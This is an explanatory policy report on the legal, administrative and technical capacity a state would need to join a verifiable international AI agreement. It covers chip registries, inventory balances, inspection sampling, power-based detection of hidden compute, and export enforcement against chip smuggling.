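# Technical capacity a state needs to join a verifiable AI agreement

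## What would a state be joining, and why does its own capacity matter?

A verifiable AI agreement is an agreement between states on artificial intelligence (AI) that allows other members, or a common inspectorate, to check whether each state is complying. No such agreement is in force, and states have so far only held talks. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, and talks between their governments on AI safety were to follow. China announced those talks as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

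Any account of what a state would need to join therefore has to rely on proposals. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, surveyed which kinds of agreement states could verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), examined what the two leading AI powers might check between themselves.

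Much of this work depends on hardware. Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centres. The computing power these chips supply, called compute, can be measured in chips or in the number of operations they perform. A model also needs data and algorithms, but Harack and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the three to control in a way others can verify, because it is a physical asset. Since chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, or 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a thousand chips of half that speed count as 500 H100-equivalents.

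### What members would have to do

The MIRI draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body. Most of the draft's duties apply equally to every party.

A party's obligations begin with chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a declared facility if it is not already in one, and give the inspectorate a register of the chips. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The party must renew it at least every 90 days. The article sets no separate timetable for states that accede later.

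Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than a hobbyist spends and much less than a frontier laboratory does. Scher and colleagues chose this limit for undeclared clusters to fit their limits on training. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a party would have to submit the code and data beforehand and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. At 8-bit precision and half their peak rate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster below the limit could reach the lower threshold quite easily but could hardly reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters this small will be hard to find. They think data centres of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and say that locating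 those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

Members must also admit inspectors. Inspectors check declared clusters continuously on site, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and possibly functions in the chips themselves. Each country can also face up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year, with access required within 24 hours of a request. If the inspectorate decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the hardware off.

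A party must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. Approval is presumed for sales to other members and denial for sales to outsiders, which gives a state that wants chips a reason to join. The test for chipmaking machines is stricter, because the United States and China must both agree to each transfer after weighing the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. This is close to an entry condition, but it applies only to transfers of these machines, not to membership.

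Finally, each party must create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden areas and to punish those who enter them. Each party must also pass any laws this requires. The inspectorate's own officials would test the models, so the draft treaty would not require members to have their own evaluators.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. A milder agreement could drop the research ban and raise the thresholds, but it would very likely still need a count of the chips, some access for inspectors and some control over where chips go next. These duties matter most for a state's capacity.

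How soon an agreement could be verified depends on its type. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI development and use. Pooling is verifiable now, and so are transfers if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules about what data centres compute are not yet verifiable. They judge that these rules would become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, with purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Even then, they expect little verification to be possible for AI-enabled weapons. A state that joined early would therefore mostly deal with visiting inspectors, while one that joined later might rely more on devices.

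Shih and colleagues emphasise that a governance goal must first be turned into a concrete claim that someone can check. An inspector could check the claim "No site on our territory holds more than 16 H100-equivalents outside the register", for example, but not "We develop AI responsibly". They discuss three complementary ways of checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and warn that the mechanisms vary in maturity. A government that signs an agreement also takes on work of its own, because it cannot honestly make a claim about the sites on its territory unless somebody in the country has checked.

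### Implementing, proving and checking

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. People often use the word for three different jobs: carrying out a rule at home, proving to others that the state has done so, and checking what other states do. These jobs require different abilities, and a good deal of pessimism about small states comes from confusing them.

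Carrying out the rule is mostly ordinary administration. Scher and colleagues list ways a government can find chips within its borders. It can legally require owners to report their clusters, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send police where it suspects smuggling. Each method requires a legal power and staff who can interpret what they find, but none requires a satellite or an AI laboratory.

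Harack and colleagues use the term Prover for a state that tries to show credibly that it is keeping to the agreement, and Verifier for whoever examines the evidence. The Prover needs records that match those kept by others, such as the chip seller. It must also be able to let foreign inspectors into buildings that belong to companies or the army. A state that monitors its own chips well can still fail to prove compliance to others. For example, if its largest cluster belongs to an intelligence service, the government may know exactly what the chips are doing and still refuse to show anyone. Another government may welcome every inspector but have no list of sites to give them.

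Checking other states is much more demanding, since it can involve satellite imagery, signals intelligence and analysts who can interpret both. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and the inspectorate passes them everything it receives. Other parties use whatever means they have. They may raise a concern or request a challenge inspection, but they don't have to build an intelligence service. So every joining state must be able to implement and to prove, but only a few need to check, and the rest have to trust findings they could not have reached alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together, which would spread the ability a little more widely.

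### Unable or unwilling?

When inspectors find a cluster that is missing from a national register, the authorities may have overlooked it or the state may have hidden it, and the two look alike from outside. Scher and colleagues want members to be confident that neither is happening, but they regard deliberate concealment as the more critical concern, especially between the United States and China.

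A state's capacity matters because cheating is harder to distinguish from honest mistakes when those mistakes are common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one state in twenty cheats, and that inspectors find a gap in a cheating state's register nine times in ten. If honest states have weak administrations and also show gaps six times in ten, finding a gap raises the probability of cheating only from 5 per cent to about 7. If honest states keep better registers and show gaps only one time in twenty, the same discovery raises it to almost 50 per cent, although the inspectors do the same work.

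Weak capacity therefore makes cheating easier to hide, and it also puts honest governments at risk. A party that receives a complaint under the MIRI draft has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. A ministry without proper records may have nothing to send by then, leaving its partners to guess whether the silence means guilt or a shortage of staff. The consequences can include extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage and military strikes against facilities where there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence.

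### Two views of why states break treaties

Scholars have long disputed how often states fail to comply with agreements because they are unable to. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom break treaties in deliberate defiance. They gave three more common causes: ambiguous language, limits on a state's capacity to do what it promised, and the time that social and economic change takes. As lawyers, they treated these causes as defences that can excuse an apparent breach if the state acted in good faith. They acknowledged that no data could confirm their starting assumption that states generally tend to comply, or the opposite assumption that states comply only when it suits them.

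Their argument about capacity depends on the kind of promise a state has made. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere bound only governments, and even a poor government can refrain from testing a bomb. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent requires more of the state, because power stations and drivers produce the gas. The state has to write laws and regulations, measure the results and punish offenders, which takes scientific judgement, competent officials and money. An AI agreement would contain both kinds of promise. In the MIRI draft, each party undertakes not to conduct oversized training runs and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. Any state can keep the first promise, but keeping the second requires the ability to detect such runs.

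Chayes and Chayes's best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. An expert group found that the great majority of those that had not reported were developing countries, most of which could not do so without technical help. Rich states also fall short. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had the most will and ability to control exports.

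Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that this is weak evidence that they would comply with demanding ones, because states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need heavier punishment in fields where each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

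The reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating once, *L* what it loses in each period of punishment, *T* the number of such periods, and *δ* the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cheating does not pay as long as

*G* ≤ *L* (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor, *δ*, at 0.95, so even endless punishment adds up to only 19 times *L*, the loss from one period of punishment. In their example, two countries would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent no punishment in the model is long enough. The exact figures depend on the assumed gains and losses, so only the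 direction of the result carries over to other fields.

They also described cases in which lack of capacity was a poor excuse for violations. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often ignored the rules until quite recently. Monitoring catches is expensive, but the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded it had they thought it in their interest. In a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), Downs reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement across a set of environmental agreements. This strong correlation shows that negotiators put more enforcement into deeper treaties, but not that those treaties would have failed without it.

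Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that the Montreal Protocol was shallow, in that it largely wrote down cuts polluters were already prepared to make. If that is right, countries failed to submit their figures even though they had little to gain from cheating. Temptation is a poor explanation for that failure, which gives the argument from capacity some support.

The two views imply different entry conditions. If Chayes and Chayes are right, an agreement should let states in early, ask for little at first, allow time for transition, and help those that fall behind. A missing report in the first year would then be a sign of where help should go. They describe this approach as common practice. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a convention that contained no substantive obligations, moved to a 50 per cent cut two years later, and by 1990 to a complete phase-out. However, they expected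 national security treaties to require stricter compliance because the stakes are so high.

If Downs and colleagues are right, the members should agree on penalties before they make the rules more demanding, and they may do better to admit only states that will rarely need to break those rules. A smaller agreement might be able to demand more of its members. Downs and colleagues wrote "We do not know" about whether states really have to choose between broad membership and demanding rules. On this view, training and equipment do nothing for a government that does not want to comply. Testing a state's capacity before it joins still has some use, because a state that has shown it can count its chips cannot later claim that it was unable to.

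I don't think one view can fit an AI agreement as a whole, because the agreement's depth depends on the state as much as on the text. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is below what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in use by 2025. Accepting that ceiling would be a drastic change for a country with companies at the frontier, so the argument for enforcement applies fully there. A country with no large cluster and no plans for one gives up almost nothing. If it fails to comply, the more likely reason is a lack of staff or laws, at least until somebody offers to pay for a place to hide a cluster.

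### Four kinds of joining state

A state's capacity prerequisites, meaning the legal, technical or administrative abilities it needs to carry out the duties of membership, should therefore depend on its position. Four profiles cover most cases.

A frontier developer is a state where companies or public bodies train frontier models, those among the most capable in existence at the time. The United States and China are the clear examples. A large chip host has at least one data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents, the threshold Scher and colleagues use for a large data centre, but does not train frontier models. The owners and users of the chips may well be foreign. A trade and transit hub is a state through which large numbers of AI chips, or servers containing them, pass for resale, assembly or onward shipment, whether or not many stay. A state with few chips has at most a handful of clusters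 above 16 H100-equivalents and little trade in AI chips.

The profiles can overlap, and the United States fits the first three. Chip-making has no profile because so few places do it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A state with such an industry would also be responsible for monitoring production.

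The table gives a rough judgement of how heavily the main duties in the MIRI draft would weigh on each profile.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large chip host | Trade and transit hub | State with few chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips and keep the register current | Heavy | Heavy | Moderate; stock moves quickly | Light; mainly showing that little is there |
| Admit inspectors | Heavy, continuous | Heavy, continuous | Moderate; warehouses and ports | Light; an occasional challenge inspection |
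| Control exports and transfers | Heavy | Moderate | Heavy | Light, unless smugglers move in |
| Limit and report training runs | Heavy | Moderate; foreign tenants | Light | Light |
| Submit models for evaluation | Heavy | Light | Light | Light |
| Police restricted research | Heavy | Moderate | Light | Light |
| Check other states | Heavy | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The last column makes the position of a state with few chips look easier than it is. Such a state has to show that nothing large is hidden on its territory, and it may have no office that has ever checked. Nuclear inspection faced a similar problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspends most routine duties for states with little or no nuclear material under the small quantities protocol. Even light duties need someone to carry them out, at minimum a customs official who can tell an AI server from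 an ordinary one.

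## How would a state account for the AI chips on its territory?

A state would need a compute registry, a national record of how many AI chips are on its territory, where they are and who holds them. The basic version needs no new technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development*. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because many data centres never train AI and the supply of advanced chips runs through a few bottlenecks.

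Counting the chips in a known building is easy, but confirming that no other building has any is much harder. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls this the problem of completeness and distinguishes it from correctness, which is whether operators use their declared chips as declared. A registry mostly has to solve the completeness problem.

### What the law would have to require

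The state first needs a law requiring chips to be declared, and the duty should fall on both the owners of the chips and whoever runs the site. Owners may not know enough to declare correctly, because the MIRI draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster. One example from Scher and colleagues is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. If three tenants own one server each, they may not realise that together they have crossed the limit.

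The law then needs a threshold, which Article II of the draft sets at 16 H100-equivalents. It counts chips in different places together if they work on the same task or if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits of data a second. In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader could have trained a large model across many small clusters that each stayed below the original limit. The memory limit nearly doubles the cost of this evasion and requires five times as many sites, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

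Because there are two limits, officials cannot rely on a count of 16 chips. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them exceed the memory limit. Parshall estimates that an eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips equals about 18 H100s, so one such server is a covered cluster by itself. The registry office needs a conversion table and somebody to update it whenever a new chip comes out.

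Smaller holdings are not on the treaty register, but under the draft, members should make reasonable efforts to notice anyone collecting loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed the clusters. It would be cheaper than full registration to have sellers report all sales and to require a full declaration only from sites above the threshold.

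Each entry in the registry should contain facts that an official can compare with a record kept by somebody else.

| Field | Purpose | Outside record for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and quantity | Converts the holding into H100-equivalents | Seller's invoice |
| Serial number | Prevents two sites from declaring the same chip | Manufacturer's shipping list |
| Owner and operator | Identifies who must answer for the chip | Company register, tax accounts |
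| Site and rack | Tells an inspector where to look | Electricity account, building permit |
| Connections | Shows whether small groups form one cluster | Purchases of network equipment |
| Transfers | Follows the chip from one holder to the next | Customs entry, the other party's filing |
| Retirement | Records when and how the chip left use | Destruction certificate |

The MIRI draft does not require members to tell the inspectorate who owns the chips. A national authority would still want this information so that it knows whom to fine for violations.

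Tracking retired chips matters because an owner can write off a chip on paper and then sell it. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the inspectorate certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

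The draft's deadline of 120 days for the first register is optimistic. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for finding clusters between 16 and 100. A state's first register will therefore probably have gaps, even if the government is honest and competent, so the law should let holders correct an early declaration without a penalty.

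### The chip balance

Once a state has a first register, it can check later ones using a method from nuclear accounting, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes. A nuclear facility counts and measures all its material and sends the IAEA an itemised list, called a physical inventory listing. The agency combines the list with the recorded changes and its inspectors' findings to calculate whether any material is missing.

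The same calculation for chips is

*U* = *S*₀ + *I* − *E* − *R* − *S*₁

where *U* is the number of chips unaccounted for, *S*₀ the opening stock, *I* imports, *E* exports, *R* retirements and *S*₁ the closing count. A country that makes AI chips would add its own production to *I*.

Suppose that a country starts the year with 12,000 H100s. It imports 8,000, exports 500 and retires 700, and at the end of the year its operators count 18,650. The balance is

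12,000 + 8,000 − 500 − 700 − 18,650 = 150 chips.

This is less than 1 per cent of the chips the country handled that year, a figure many warehouse operators would accept. But 150 H100s are enough for nine clusters of 16, none of which would have to appear in the register. If all 150 chips were put together in one place, they could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 78 days, using the speed assumptions that Scher and colleagues apply to 16 chips.

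Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and can be counted exactly. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid can only measure it approximately, so a small difference between its records and its stock may be measurement error. For chips, the difference should be zero. If it isn't, the registry office can list the missing serial numbers and ask the last known holder of each. Some of the chips may have been on a lorry on the day of the count, or in a scrapped server for which nobody filed a certificate.

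The office should also draw up a balance for each site, because errors can cancel out in a national total. If one operator loses 150 chips and another counts 150 of its chips twice, the country appears to have lost none.

A balance of zero does not rule out undeclared or missing chips. Chips smuggled into the country do not appear in any of the terms. If officials miss a cluster in both the opening stock and the closing count, the two errors cancel. An operator who has secretly sold 150 chips can also declare that they are still in their racks, which makes the closing count 18,800 and the balance zero.

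### What inspection adds

To catch that operator, somebody has to go and look, although not at every rack. If a share *p* of the racks at a large site differs from the declaration, the probability that a random check of *n* racks finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of racks are misdeclared and inspectors check 59 at random, the chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 59 are enough for 1,000 racks or for 10,000, but it rises sharply when inspectors want to detect a smaller fraud. If only 1 per cent of the racks are misdeclared, they have to check 299 for the same confidence.

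At a site with 12,000 H100s in 375 racks of 32, a 5 per cent fraud would involve 19 racks, or about 600 chips. The 150 chips from the earlier example would fill only five racks, and checking 59 racks would find at least one of those five about 58 per cent of the time. An authority that wants a better chance of detecting a 150-chip fraud has to check more racks or inspect more often.

The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the sample. Inspectors should therefore choose the racks after the operator has filed the declaration and make sure that nobody moves equipment during the visit. They also have to read serial numbers, since an empty casing looks much like a full one from a distance. If they find one false rack, they have good reason to count the whole site.

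### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Sampling only works at sites on the register. To find unregistered sites, a state has to compare the register with records that chip holders do not control.

Seller records are the best place to start. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales data from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They rate this as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. A seller may not know who has the chips after its first buyer resells them. Customs entries add the importer and the date, so officials can look for chips that a foreign company reports shipping but no importer declared. Smuggled chips have no customs entry, which is one reason a registry also depends on export enforcement abroad.

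Public information can fill some of the gaps. Twice a day, an internal IAEA database collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activity. The agency's analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them. Krawec proposes a public equivalent for AI, which could include information on computer hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission, and a small registry office could use it at little cost.

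Power monitoring looks more promising as a check than it did a year ago. Scher and colleagues considered it useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but Parshall argues that it can work for clusters as small as 16. Sixteen H100s in ordinary servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes use. A load of that size would be hard to hide on an ordinary household connection.

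A business could hide a training cluster more easily, but the cluster's pattern of electricity use is unusual. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Parshall looked at a sample of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts and found only six where the average usually exceeded 90 per cent of the peak. Inspectors could visit every building with such a profile.

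Power companies already look for hidden loads on their networks. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This is good evidence that a utility can find loads of this size when the power is stolen, but the same comparison would not reveal a hidden cluster whose operator pays the bill.

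An evader could also put the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could each hide 16 chips this way. Meter readings would not show which sites had chips, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random. A larger secret training run would need more sites, so inspectors would need fewer visits to find one.

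| Secret training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Random visits a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall concludes that the task is manageable, if not perfect. But the smallest run in the table is ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling. A run at that ceiling needs only one such site, and inspectors would have to make about 112,000 visits a year to find it among 235,000 with the same confidence. Random visits could therefore enforce a much looser ceiling than the draft's.

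The method also has a gap where operators generate their own power, which Parshall leaves for later work. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that the AI company xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus supercomputer in Tennessee before the site had a full grid connection. Those turbines were widely known, but a smaller set might go unnoticed. Parshall's figures are also for the United States, where about 85 per cent of commercial meters record use at least every hour. The technique is not limited to the richest countries, since Malaysia's power company used smart meters to find 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025. But where blackouts are common and many businesses run diesel generators, the utility may have little useful data.

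### What a meter can show about use

Closer measurements can also show what declared chips are doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available language models, or handled one of 25 other workloads, including idling. Their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

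They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use in four ways and made another 680 recordings. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned only from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training runs under three of the disguises. The fourth spreads small updates to part of the model between stretches of ordinary use, and the detector caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights, and detection rose to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

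These are strong results for a single chip, but nobody has yet shown that the detector works on other types. The inspector also needs physical access to the hardware, and probably a permanent presence on the site. A less intrusive option is a power meter outside the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such a meter can detect training hidden in a workload the operator has declared as ordinary use. Over a long run, the paper's test caught most disguised training within a day, though an operator could weaken it by varying the amount of real work in each step.

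Both methods can be used to check whether a registry's entries are correct. They could expose an operator who falsely declares that 2,000 chips are used only to answer customers' questions, but they would miss another 2,000 chips in an undiscovered building.

### Staff and powers of entry

Checking declared sites takes few people. If two inspectors need half an hour for each rack, they can check 59 racks in about four working days. A single pair could inspect five sites of that size every quarter with 80 days of work a year. The country would also need a lawyer, an engineer who can read a network diagram, and people to match declarations with sales and customs records. A dozen people might be enough for such a country, if they can keep up with new hardware.

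Searching for undeclared chips takes more staff. If a pair of inspectors can visit two businesses a day on 220 days a year, covering the United States would take six pairs based on Parshall's figure for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and 55 pairs based on the figure for 10²⁵.

The legal powers may be harder to get than the staff. The authority must be able to demand records from sellers, data-centre operators and power companies, and to punish false declarations. At declared sites, it needs the right to enter without notice, open the racks and bring foreign inspectors. Governments already have such powers in other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector on the premises.

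Random visits to large electricity users are much more intrusive, because inspectors would enter factories, hospitals and cold stores that have given no cause for suspicion. American law protects businesses less than homes against searches, and Parshall notes that inspectors can obtain administrative warrants. A court can grant one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence against the particular business. A country whose courts always require individual suspicion would have to change its law or do without random visits. It could still investigate tips and unusual electricity bills.

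Access to electricity data raises a legal problem because meter readings also show when people are at home. Sacramento's power company gave the police lists of customers with unusually high use, and a civil liberties group challenged this in court. Limiting the search to commercial meters would avoid much of this conflict, and Parshall's figures suggest it would miss little, because a 16-chip cluster is conspicuous in a home.

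### What governments collect today

No government is known to keep a complete register of the AI chips on its territory, but several rules in force serve part of the same purpose.

The European Union comes closest on data centres. Under a 2024 regulation, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their floor area, electricity and water use, and waste heat to a European database every year, but not the number or type of their chips. At the rated power of an H100 server, 500 kilowatts can run about 390 chips, so a cluster 24 times the MIRI limit could stay out of the database. In the United States, ARI is still campaigning for a common standard for reporting data centres' energy use.

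Rules on training runs apply to developers, not hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. This duty covers models for the European market wherever they were trained, so the notifications do not show which chips are in Europe. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report the location and power of their largest clusters. That requirement was the closest thing in American law to a compute registry, but it covered only clusters of about 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) treats both training thresholds as common reference points for auditing AI.

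Chip tracking exists mainly at the border. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set new criteria for licences to export certain advanced chips to China, and a presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of covered chips meant for customers abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Both measures create records of chips that cross the American border. They do not cover the much larger stock already inside the country, or chips after their first foreign buyer resells them.

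Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could fill these gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Krawec is less hopeful. Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, looked for an AI equivalent of each, and considered whether it was feasible technically, institutionally, politically and in the near future. A public database of open information scored high, and voluntary reporting by developers scored medium. Detailed hardware inventories, the equivalent of the nuclear inventory listing, scored low because no international body could compel companies to submit them.

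The two ratings are compatible. The technology for a registry is simple, but Krawec finds no authority with the power to demand the data. Such an authority has to be international only if the list goes to an international inspectorate. A parliament can order companies on its territory to declare their chips to a ministry, under the same promise of confidentiality that Krawec recommends for international reports. A state that did so before any agreement existed would have several years of balances to show when it applied to join, and would already have found most of the errors in its first count.

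## What does it take to stop AI chips being diverted across borders?

A compute registry stays accurate only if chips cannot leave the country without a record. Export enforcement is meant to prevent unrecorded exports. It consists of the licensing, customs checks, investigations and penalties used to keep controlled goods from prohibited users. The MIRI draft's limits on chip transfers would depend on this enforcement.

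Almost all the evidence on stopping AI chip diversion comes from the US controls that have restricted sales to China since October 2022. These controls are an imperfect guide to a treaty because the United States wrote the rules alone and asks transit states to help enforce them, while traders inside China can legally sell the chips once they arrive. If China belonged to an agreement, its police and customs would have to act against that trade, and smugglers would probably find it harder to reach buyers.

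### How many chips get through

Smugglers brought about 466,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The 90 per cent range is 211,000 to about 1.1 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 without naming its author, and that figure most likely comes from Epoch AI too. Many of the smuggled chips were faster than the H100, so Epoch AI's median is higher in H100-equivalents, at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the compute in China. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents.

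Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted from legitimate trade. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for almost nine-tenths of them. Epoch AI discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled up the rest to allow for undetected smuggling.

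The estimate of total smuggling depends mostly on the share that is detected. If the alleged cases really did bring 130,000 H100-equivalents into China, for example, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, 520,000 at 25 per cent and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

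The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the published figure blends them.

Their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the market estimate takes much of its input from earlier work by Grunewald and Fist at the think tank CNAS (2025), and the ChinaTalk figure builds on the same work. Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. They relied partly on press reports and on 132 listings in three Chinese online marketplaces, and warned that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable. The order of magnitude still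 seems sound. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range would fill 18,000 clusters of the size at which the MIRI draft would require registration.

Customs records can help detect diversion without relying on what sellers tell reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, partly because they treat goods in transit differently. But the gap is large, and one competent analyst at a customs service could have found it.

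### Seven links

Export enforcement works as a chain of tasks, usually spread over several ministries.

| Link | Staff | Law | Data | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Chip engineers | Power to name goods and update the list quickly | Performance of each new chip | Officers have no grounds to hold a shipment |
| Licensing office | Licensing officers, engineers | Power to refuse a sale or attach conditions | Buyers' owners and trading history | Front companies buy openly |
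| Customs targeting | Analysts, trained port officers | Power to open and detain goods, including goods in transit | Cargo declarations, sellers' records | Servers pass as ordinary electronics |
| End-use checks after delivery | Inspectors | Right of entry as a condition of the licence | Serial numbers, delivery addresses | Nobody notices when chips move on |
| Investigation | Investigators, accountants | Power to demand company and bank records | Tips, trade data, failed checks | Seizures stop single shipments, and the organisers carry on |
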